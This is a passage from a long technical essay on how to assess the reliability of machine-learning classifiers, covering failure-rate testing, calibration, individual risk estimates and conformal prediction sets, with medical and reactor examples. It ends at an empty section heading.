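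They also ask whether a developer's past success could justify such a belief. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short. They conclude that combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

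One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. A system that must be safer than that needs separate protection of the kind that reactor engineers use. In 2011 they objected to readers treating such figures as a universal limit. The failure probability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests.

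The standards are not much help with this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished to find that users of the standard still disagreed about what failure rate one could claim for software built by the methods it recommends for a given SIL.

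### Adding prior evidence cautiously

The usual Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and few engineers could defend one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) helped develop an alternative, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports and calculates the result for the least favourable prior consistent with them.

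Suppose that, after reviewing a system's design, an engineer is 90% sure that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. She wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate her belief allows, and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n tests without failure, the probability that her claim is true is at least

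0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 830 tests, compared with 3,000 for the plan without prior evidence. If she had been only 50% sure at the start, she would need about 3,270. The 95% here is the probability that the claim itself is true, given her beliefs, unlike the 95% in the plan without prior evidence.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) uses the same idea to find the lowest probability that software will run without failure in the future. An operator may find this more useful than a limit on the failure rate, because it concerns the operation ahead.

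With conservative inference, the engineer does not have to assume details of the prior that she cannot justify, but she still needs a good reason to be 90% sure. For a learned classifier, she has no written specification to base that confidence on.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

A method developed mainly at the University of Liverpool is meant to get more evidence from the classifier itself. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability of misclassification per input, which is the chance that the classifier gets the next random case wrong. Their main example, a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, has points in a square that belong to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps.

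1. Divide the square into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same true class. The closest points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers used cells 0.004 wide, which gave a grid of 250 by 250.
2. Estimate how often a new point will fall in each cell, by smoothing the distribution of the points already collected.
3. Estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each cell, by generating random points there and comparing its answers with the cell's true class.
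4. Multiply each cell's error rate by the probability that a point falls there, and add up the results.

In symbols, if a point falls in cell i with probability wᵢ and the classifier is wrong there with probability λᵢ, the total is

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ.

This is the same sum as in the reactor example with lost cooling and contaminated feed, but with 62,500 cells instead of two causes. Both estimates for each cell are uncertain, and the researchers combine these uncertainties into an upper bound for the total. They treat the estimates as independent, which they admit is hard to justify.

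The third step requires the true class of every cell. If a cell contains labelled points, the researchers take the class from them. If those points come from both classes, the researchers cautiously count every answer in the cell as wrong. Empty cells are the most difficult, and the researchers assign them the class that the classifier predicts most often.

They tried the method on the Siemens data and two other artificial datasets.

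| Dataset | Error on separate test points | Estimated misclassification per input | Upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The bounds look very precise, but they don't account for the possibility that an assumption is wrong. If the test points reflect actual use, as Zhao and colleagues assume for the data in general, the first two columns estimate the same thing. Yet with sparse data the ordinary test found nearly ten times as many errors. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change their answers. The vote in empty cells may be another reason, because if a classifier is consistently wrong in an empty cell, its answer wins the vote and it gets a perfect score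 there. This would also explain why the gap is largest where data are sparse and smallest where they are dense.

### Images have too many cells

The grid can't be used for images because even a small picture with 784 pixels has 784 dimensions, and splitting each in half gives about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, used those numbers to estimate how common different images were, and checked only the most common cells. The estimated misclassification rate was 3.7% for a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with an ordinary test error of 2.4%, and 23% for small colour photographs, compared with 8.5%. In both cases, small random changes to the images revealed errors that the ordinary test had missed. Zhao and colleagues gave no confidence bounds for these estimates.

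A fuller version of the method does give bounds. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) choose a random sample of the collected images, test small changes to each, and average the error rates, giving more weight to images that are more common in use. But this covers only the collected images and small changes to them. And if the collection already reflects actual use, common images appear in it more often, so weighting them again gives them too much influence.

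Dong and colleagues acknowledge remaining difficulties, including learning the operational profile from little data and finding the right label for a new image. They doubt that anyone has an equally rigorous method with weaker assumptions. They may be right, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the assumptions hold for a particular product.

### How low the rate has to be

The required failure rate depends on the rest of the system. Dong and colleagues show how to derive it for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. They start with a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry in which a team asks what would happen if each flow in a system were absent, late or wrong. For example, if the vehicle mislabels an object, it could plan a bad route and come too close to a pipeline.

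They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vehicle is allowed to come too close on at most 1 mission in 10,000. This happens only if the classifier fails to recognise a pipeline and the sonar also fails, and the sonar fails on 1 mission in 100. If the two failures are independent, the classifier can fail on at most 1 mission in 100. If it has to recognise 20 objects on each mission, it can miss at most about 1 object in 2,000, and showing this takes about 6,000 tests without a failure.

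Someone still has to decide how many accidents are tolerable. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but note that there is little data on how often people make such mistakes.

Dong and colleagues applied the cell method to the underwater vehicle's object detector and to a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. They also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. This improved the estimated reliability of the underwater detector. On the ground robot, it reduced the detector's average precision (a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) on ordinary images from 0.99 to 0.80. They warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

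### A statistical certificate for AI regulation

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to require evidence of this kind. Since the EU's AI Act sets no failure rate, they propose a two-stage procedure. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and describes the conditions under which it must hold, such as a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. Then the developer tests the system and gets a certificate if an upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit.

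Separating the two stages is useful because how many failures a society should accept is not a technical question, and an authority would have to answer it in public before the developer sees the results. The tests don't require access to the model's internals, so an independent body could repeat them. A significant update, or a change in how people use the system, would require a new certificate.

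The tests use a tool that starts with an image the classifier gets right. The tool makes many copies of the image with small random changes and records the highest score the classifier gives to a wrong class for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tool can use the curve to estimate how often a wrong class would score high enough to cause an error, even if none of the copies caused one. It repeats this for many images and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a limit on how far the average is likely to be from the true value.

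Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's automatic braking system and a target of one failure in a billion hours, but they do not report results from an actual system. The target looks unattainable with this procedure. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 images for a margin of 1%, but more than 2 × 10¹⁸ for a margin of one in a billion. A computer testing a billion images a second would need over 70 years to test that many. The developer would also have to convert the hourly target into a rate per image, which would be even stricter because a camera takes many images an hour.

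The bell curve doesn't remove this problem. In one experiment with typing errors, the tool estimated that a language model would give a stable answer 94.44% of the time, when the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

The certificate does not cover ordinary mistakes on unaltered images, because the tool starts only with images that the classifier gets right. It also does not cover deliberate attacks, fairness or inputs outside the agreed conditions. If the scores do not follow a bell curve, even after a mathematical adjustment, the developer must narrow the conditions or check every possible input, which is rarely feasible. Levy and Perl acknowledge that testing with random changes can miss a small region where the classifier fails badly.

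### The next random case and the next patient

Suppose a hospital tests its retinal classifier on 3,000 randomly chosen patients and finds no errors. It can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that 1 patient in 2,000 is scanned on the same make of scanner as Patient B, and that the classifier is wrong about all of these patients but right about everyone else. The hospital's claim is true even though Patient B's result is certain to be wrong. There is a 22% chance that the 3,000 test patients included nobody scanned on that make.

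A Bayesian calculation can give the probability of an error on the next patient. If the hospital began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, that probability is 1 in 3,002 after 3,000 correct answers. This figure applies only if the hospital knows nothing about the patient except that she comes from the same population. It no longer applies once the hospital knows, for example, which scanner took her scan.

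## The probability attached to a single case

An overall failure rate is the same for every patient, but a classifier's score varies from one patient to the next. People can read it as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. Let s(X) be the score for a random case X, and let Y be 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is not. Calibration means that

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p) = p

for every score p that the classifier gives. Among patients with a score of 0.20, for example, 20% should have the disease.

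Suppose a hospital tries three models on the same 1,000 patients, of whom 150 have the disease.

| Patients | With the disease | Observed rate | Model 1 score | Model 2 score | Model 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Model 1 is calibrated. Model 2 ranks the patients in the same order, so it has the same AUC (0.78), but only 60% of the patients with a score of 0.90 have the disease. The hospital could correct this by replacing each score with the observed rate of disease at that score. Model 3 gives every patient the base rate (prevalence). It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and it cannot help a doctor decide whom to treat.

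*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) makes the same point with weather forecasts. If it rains on alternate days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who gives 100% for every wet day and 0% for every dry day.

Anyone checking calibration has to allow for chance. Even if Model 1 is perfectly calibrated, anywhere from 46 to 74 of 300 patients with a score of 0.20 could easily have the disease. Very low probabilities, such as a plant classifier's score of 0.001, are hard to check for the same reason that very low failure rates are.

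A model can also lose its calibration in a new population. Riley and colleagues show results from a breast cancer model tested on new patients. Among patients with an estimated five-year recurrence risk of 0.2, the 95% interval for the actual risk was about 0.25 to 0.45.

### Calibration within many groups

A calibrated score can still be wrong for a subgroup. Suppose 1,000 patients get a score of 0.97 from the retinal classifier and 970 of them have the disease. Among the 1,000 patients, 950 were scanned on the familiar scanner, and 940 of those (99%) have the disease. The other 50 were scanned on Patient B's make of scanner, and only 30 of them (60%) have it. The score is correct for the 1,000 patients together but far too high for these 50.

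Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Someone first specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap. For every group G in the collection, the classifier must approximately satisfy

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p, X is in G) = p.

If the collection of groups includes each make of scanner, the classifier can no longer give both sets of patients a score of 0.97. A model that gives everyone the base rate also fails, unless every group has the same rate. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes this requirement as protection against "algorithmic stereotyping", in which a model gives similar predictions to all members of a group despite their differences.

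Developers usually achieve multicalibration with a program that finds the group in which the scores are furthest from the observed rates, corrects those scores, and repeats until every group is within a set tolerance. The resulting scores are useful to people who weigh harms differently. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), a developer can convert the scores into nearly optimal decisions for a broad family of such weightings.

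The guarantee covers only the groups that someone specified or the program found. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that experiments with one leading clinical method used at most three attributes (race or ethnicity, gender and type of insurance), giving about 14 to 28 combinations. In *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, mostly researchers at Meta, partly attribute industry's limited interest in multicalibration to the need to specify groups by hand. Their own method does not need a list of protected groups, but no method can correct the scores for Patient B's scanner without labelled cases from it.

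Hospitals may also struggle to check a model they have bought. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that measuring how far an existing model is from being multicalibrated can take more computation than training a multicalibrated one.

### Which group's rate is the patient's risk?

Suppose 12% of a clinic's diabetic patients have serious eye disease. The rate is 8% among the women, 20% among people who have had diabetes for more than 15 years, and 6% among people with well-controlled blood sugar. All four rates are correct, and one patient belongs to all four groups. If her doctor treats anyone whose risk is above 10%, he or she would treat her based on the 12% or 20% rate, but not based on the 8% or 6% rate.

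The doctor could look only at patients who share all her characteristics, but there may be just nine of them. If he adds her weight, her medication and the make of the scanner, she may be the only one left. This is the reference class problem, which *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. The paper objects that people who treat a calibrated score as an individual's probability give no argument for moving from the group to the individual.

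Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that an estimated risk is the probability of the event among people with the same values for the model's predictors. Adding or removing a predictor changes this group and therefore the risk. They conclude that truly individual risks do not exist.

Dawid shows that the problem remains even with unlimited data. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams, but 60% of students fail statistics. Either figure could serve as his risk of failing statistics, depending on whether one compares this exam with Karl's other exams or Karl with the other students. A good estimate should use both his ability and the difficulty of the exam, but it is not obvious how to combine them.

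### Dawid's tests of a forecaster

Dawid then reverses the problem, starting with a forecaster who has somehow given every individual a probability and asking what we can learn about those probabilities from group frequencies. He describes four increasingly strict tests.

1. The average forecast matches the overall rate of the event.
2. It rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value. This is ordinary calibration.
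3. The average forecast also matches the rate in subsets chosen without looking at the weather, such as every second day. The forecaster who always says 50% fails this test if wet and dry days alternate.
4. The match holds in every subset that someone could select using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

The fourth test is so strict that two forecasters who use the same information and both pass it must eventually give almost identical forecasts. Group frequencies therefore determine individual probabilities, but only in the long run. A forecaster could change the probabilities of any finite number of people and still pass, so the test does not determine the risk of any one patient. No general procedure is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass.

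These probabilities also depend on the information available. Suppose a doctor who knows only a patient's age and symptoms correctly gives a risk of 40%. A blood test might divide such patients into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 70%, which average 40%. All three figures are correct given the information behind them, but a doctor who has the blood result should use it.

Dawid concludes that people can judge a forecaster by their record on groups, and can have limited confidence in the next forecast if that record is good. In his view, they should not judge the forecaster by how close the forecasts are to the "objective" individual risks, because "there are no such things". He adds that using more detail makes a forecast more specific but harder to validate, so it may be worth leaving some information out.

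### When good models disagree about one patient

Developers make many choices besides which predictors to use. Barreñada and colleagues studied these other choices by training 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. All the models used the same six predictors but differed in the algorithm, the treatment of missing data, the definitions of some measurements, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients. The researchers then applied every model to the same 100 patients.

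With 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned only 0.04 on average when only the random sample changed. When everything varied, the average span was 0.39, and for one patient it covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 10% for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a given patient. With only 400 training patients, the average span was 0.46 when everything varied, so more data barely helped.

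These figures probably overstate the disagreement among good models, because the models varied in quality. Their average AUC was 0.93, but individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some would have been worse than useless for deciding on surgery. Other studies compare models that perform more alike. *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* reports that models with equal clinical utility can give the same patient very different risks, which can lead to different treatment. Pearson, writing in the trade publication HealthExec, reports that a study of cardiovascular disease found the same with 19 models that all performed well on the whole population.

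Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that disagreements between models about individual probabilities can be resolved. Suppose two models give the same 500 patients average risks of 30% and 10%, and 60 of the patients (12%) turn out to have the disease. The first model clearly overestimates the risk in this group, and lowering its estimates there by 18 percentage points reduces its mean squared error in the group by 0.18², or 0.0324. The procedure is then repeated on another large group where the models disagree, correcting whichever model is wrong. Each correction reduces the error, so the process soon ends with two models that agree about nearly everyone.

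The method needs enough outcomes from a population that both sides accept as relevant. If one model comes from Leuven and the other from Rome, their developers must first agree on which patients the next patient will resemble. Even if the models' predictions then agree, they may not be right. Roth and colleagues point out that no one could tell from weather records whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or God chose the wet days at random before time began.

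They also consider Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They cannot determine his risk, but they can guarantee that such cases are few enough for a hospital to have experts review each one.

### Measuring the uncertainty of one estimate

The most common way to measure how far an estimate depends on the training data is the bootstrap, which has four steps.

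1. Draw a new training set of the same size at random from the original one, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole training procedure on it, including any selection of predictors.
3. Record the new model's estimate for the patient.
4. Do this hundreds of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

Kompa and colleagues did this 1,000 times for two patients whose estimated risks of heart disease were 55% and 65%. The standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. They suggest that a doctor needs more information about the second patient before deciding.

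A model can need far more data to give stable estimates for individuals than to perform well overall. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, models trained on 456 people had fairly stable calibration curves, but the estimated probabilities for some individuals ranged from about 0 to 1. A breast cancer example in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* needed at least 355 participants by the usual criteria, but 920 to keep the ranges around selected patients' estimated probabilities no wider than 0.2. For cardiovascular disease, *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores* found that individual risk estimates were highly unstable even in models trained on 10,000 people.

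Retraining a large model hundreds of times is expensive, and a hospital that has bought a finished model usually cannot do it. Schulam and Saria developed a shortcut called resampling uncertainty estimation, which trains the model only once. A bootstrap sample amounts to giving each training case a new weight, equal to the number of times it was drawn. The shortcut estimates how the model's parameters would change in response:

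θ* ≈ θ − H⁻¹L(w − w₀).

Here θ is the fitted parameters, θ* is an estimate of the parameters that retraining would give, w is the new weights, and w₀ is the original weights, all equal to 1. Each column of L is a gradient, which describes how the loss on one training case changes with the parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves in each direction. The computer calculates H⁻¹L once, and each new sample then needs only a multiplication.

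Schulam and Saria used a small neural network on eight regression datasets to test whether the resulting uncertainty could identify predictions with large errors. Their method usually did better than three alternatives that also work on a model that has already been trained. But on data from a power plant, every method had an AUC below 0.56, so an engineer could hardly have used any of them to tell bad predictions from good ones. The method also needs a lot of computing resources for large networks. With a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, although approximations can avoid storing them all.

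### Effective sample size

"A standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points" means little to most patients. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert it into a number of similar patients. If N patients each have a risk p, the share who have the event varies from sample to sample with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The effective sample size is the N that makes this equal to the variance of the model's estimate:

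N = p(1 − p) / variance of the estimate.

For Kompa and colleagues' first heart patient, it is 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.076², or about 43. For the second it is about 10.

Thomassen and colleagues trained five types of model on 23,034 American heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days. All five had an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83 on patients from other countries, but their effective sample sizes were very different.

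| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (a more cautious form of regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

The highest figure exceeds the number of patients in the data. This is possible because logistic regression assumes a simple relationship between the predictors and the risk, which lets it use data from very different patients to estimate each patient's risk. The effective sample size is calculated as if that assumption were correct. A model that gave everyone the average death rate would be useless, but it would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for every patient, so a hospital shouldn't choose a model by effective sample size alone.

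The estimates also depend on the resampling method. In simulations, the ordinary bootstrap gave effective sample sizes that were much too high for the random forest and too low for the neural network. Thomassen and colleagues got better results by using the fitted model to generate new outcomes for the same patients and then retraining on those outcomes.

They suggest telling a patient that a prediction is effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age, sex and disease stage. They note that if the doctor mentions only age and other illnesses, the patient might ask, "but were any of them women?" Patient B could also ask whether any of them were scanned on her scanner.

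### The argument for telling each patient

Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argued in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (2023) that accurate predictions are not enough.

1. A doctor advises one patient at a time, and patients differ in ways that affect diagnosis and treatment.
2. A model that is accurate on average may be unreliable for some of them.
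3. Nobody knows the right answer when the doctor has to decide, so she needs to know how uncertain the model is about this patient.
4. The model's own score may not show this, because a badly trained model can be confident and wrong.
5. Methods now exist that can measure uncertainty for each patient. Banerji and colleagues recommend conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of one.

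They conclude that clinical tools must convey this uncertainty. The evidence for the first, second and fourth premises is strong. The evidence for the fifth is weaker, and Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025), themselves call the necessary statistical frameworks "currently incomplete". A bootstrap range, for example, leaves out most of the variation that Barreñada and colleagues found, because it keeps the hospital and the type of model fixed.

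Riley and colleagues recommend that developers calculate and report the uncertainty of each estimate, but they do not think doctors should always pass it on to patients. They argue that reporting it would, among other things, let reviewers and regulators see whether a model had too little data, and let hospitals see whether its estimates were less certain for some groups. In one study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy, the estimated risk of needing acute care was more uncertain for Black patients than for others.

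Barreñada and colleagues add that a hospital can justify using a model without trustworthy individual estimates if decisions based on it improve results for patients overall. This holds even if an equally good model would have led to different advice for some patients. That is a good reason to use the model, but it does not help a doctor decide when to overrule it.

### When a range changes the decision

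The third premise, that a doctor needs to know the model's uncertainty, faces an objection from decision theory. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of disease at 12%, with a range of 4% to 25%, and treatment is worthwhile above 10%. That threshold implies that leaving a diseased patient untreated is 9 times as bad as treating a healthy one. If a needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 if the doctor treats this patient and 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 if not. The doctor should treat her, and should do the same if the range were 11% to 13%, because only the average risk enters the calculation.

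Applying this reasoning still requires calculating the average correctly. In Riley and colleagues' prostate cancer example, averaging over the plausible models moved the risk from just above the patient's threshold to just below it. So the developer may need to work out the uncertainty even if the doctor never sees it.

The range itself becomes useful when the doctor has another option. Suppose a specialist centre has a model built on far more patients, which would show whether this patient's risk is really 4% or 25%. For the average to be 12%, the chances of these two answers must be about 62% and 38%. If the answer is 4%, the doctor will not treat, and the expected harm is 0.04 × 9 = 0.36. If it is 25%, she will treat, and the expected harm is 0.75. The average is

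0.62 × 0.36 + 0.38 × 0.75 = 0.51,

compared with 0.88 for treating at once. Consulting the centre is therefore worthwhile unless the delay does more than 0.37 units of harm. If the only possible answers were 11% and 13%, she would treat in either case and the consultation would be pointless.

The range can be irrelevant even when a further test is available. If a biopsy can show for certain whether the patient has the disease, its value depends on the 12% and not on the range, because the biopsy result replaces the estimate.

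The range also helps a doctor combine the estimate with other evidence. A range of 4% to 25% around 12% corresponds to an effective sample size of about 37. Suppose the hospital's own records show 6 cases among 100 similar patients. If both figures describe the same kind of patient, pooling them gives a risk of about 7.6%, and the doctor should not treat. If the model's estimate had an effective sample size of 1,000, the pooled risk would be 11.5%, and the doctor should treat.

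Plant operators often have fewer options. If the reactor classifier estimates a 3% chance of danger with a range of 1% to 8%, the whole range exceeds the 0.1% shutdown threshold, and there may be no time to consult anyone. Engineers can still use such ranges beforehand to find operating conditions for which the classifier needs more data.

### How doctors and patients respond to ranges

Existing tools differ in whether they show a range around a patient's estimated risk. Riley and colleagues compare two that predict the outcome of a traumatic brain injury. CRASH gives an imaginary 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT shows only a single figure.

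Patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty of their own predictions. One member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival. The member said that knowing the range around that figure might have led to different treatment and would have left the family better informed. The member also accepted that some patients would not want to know, especially if only one treatment was available.

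However, *Effective sample size* (2023), an earlier paper on the measure, cites findings that hearing about uncertainty can make patients more worried. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards, which guide the design of material for patients, advise caution because uncertainty can be distressing and hard to understand, and nobody yet knows the best way to explain it. A review that Riley and colleagues cite found that doctors' and patients' reactions may depend on their characteristics and values, and on how the information is presented. Some researchers suggest using words such as "our best estimate", or giving a number only when it is certain enough.

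People can reasonably react differently to the same uncertainty range. Riley and colleagues imagine two men who each have an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. One is 85 and has several other illnesses, and he might decide against a biopsy. The other is a healthy 40-year-old who has more to gain from early treatment, so he might ask for more information.

This evidence is mostly about what people want and how they feel, so it does not show that ranges lead to better decisions. A range could also give false reassurance. A patient who hears "between 4% and 25%" may assume her risk is almost certainly within those limits, even though a model from another hospital might estimate it at 40%.

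## Prediction sets and what their coverage promises

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a classifier's single answer with a prediction set. This is a list of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A range around a patient's estimated risk usually comes with no such guarantee. As *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains, the method builds on an existing model instead of solving the prediction problem again. A hospital can therefore apply it to a classifier it has bought, if it has some labelled cases of its own.

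### Building a set from 99 past cases

Split conformal prediction is the most practical version. It needs calibration cases, which are labelled cases not used to train the classifier. Suppose a hospital has 99 of them and wants 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of its prediction sets contain the true label.

1. Run the classifier on each calibration case and measure how badly it fits the true label. A common measure of this misfit is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
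2. Sort the 99 misfits from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cutoff.
3. For a new patient, calculate the misfit of every possible label.
4. Put every label whose misfit is at or below the cutoff into the set.

If the cutoff is 0.85, a label needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be in the set. For a patient with probabilities of 0.70 for a healthy retina, 0.20 for diabetic retinopathy, 0.07 for macular degeneration and 0.03 for glaucoma, the set contains "healthy" and "diabetic retinopathy".

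With n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff is the misfit at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the position exceeds n, there is no cutoff and the set must include every label. A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 99% target needs 99, and a 99.9% target needs 999.

### Why the guarantee holds

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is true if they are all random draws from the same population. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares exchangeability to the industrial idea of a stable, in-control process.

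1. Imagine knowing the new patient's true label and calculating its misfit, which makes 100 misfits in total.
2. Since every order is equally likely, the new patient's misfit is equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.
3. The true label gets into the set if the new misfit is among the 90 smallest.
4. The probability of this is 90/100, or 90%. Ties between misfits can only raise it.

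The proof does not require the classifier to be good. A bad classifier fits many true labels badly, which raises the cutoff and makes the sets larger. Huang (2026) notes in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that the sets tend to be uninformative when the model is poor.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration cases the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases, the long-run coverage of one hospital's sets will usually be between 83% and 95%, and with 1,000 cases between 88% and 92%. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) states that at a 95% level no more than 5% of sets will miss the true outcome. That is correct on average, but a particular factory's sets could miss somewhat more often.

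### What an average of 90% can hide

The guarantee concerns marginal coverage, the share of all cases, taken together, whose set contains the true label. If coverage is 95% for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, marginal coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The hospital has met its target, but patients in the smaller group are more likely than not to get a set that leaves out their diagnosis.

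Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, built prediction sets for photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage was on target, but it was above the target only for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma, the most dangerous.

The gap can be much larger when one outcome is rare. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of death in intensive care, using 106,488 patient records from 82 hospitals. With one of the paper's methods, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the prediction sets included "death" for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so predicting "survives" for everyone would have given about the same overall coverage. Multiplying every patient's predicted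 odds of death by four and recalibrating raised coverage of deaths to 59.3%, while overall coverage hardly changed.

Banerji and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual. The prediction set varies from patient to patient, but the 90% coverage is not the chance that any particular patient's set contains the correct answer.

### Why no method can promise 90% to everyone

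A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which is coverage among people with exactly her features. If C(X) is the prediction set for case X, this means

P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee the stated coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about the population. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for numerical outcomes, such as a change in blood pressure. If features vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient.

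No two patients have exactly the same features if those features are measured finely enough. The calibration data therefore contain nobody exactly like a new patient, and cannot rule out that people exactly like her have a different disease from everyone who is nearly like her. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for each patient in any conceivable population must allow for this, so it has to include each label at least 90% of the time, whatever the data show. With four possible diagnoses, the average set would contain at least 3.6 of them.

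Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of all patients then get a set that omits the true answer, and even if they all belong to one subgroup that makes up 10% of the population, they are only 5% of that subgroup. But sets with 99.5% coverage are usually much larger than sets with 95% coverage, and they proved that essentially no method can do better than this crude approach.

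Their proof covers every possible subgroup, including collections of people with nothing in common. A doctor might be satisfied with a guarantee for groups of similar patients, which is achievable when there are few features and many cases. But for a slightly stricter form of this guarantee, the same limit applies once there are more than twice as many features as cases. If the features are the pixels of a scan, a million-pixel image would require at least half a million cases to avoid this limit.

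These results don't rule out good coverage for individuals in practice. If risk changes smoothly with the features, some methods come closer to conditional coverage as the data grow. But the hospital then has to assume that risk does change smoothly, and a new scanner can make that assumption false.

### Separate cutoffs for groups and classes

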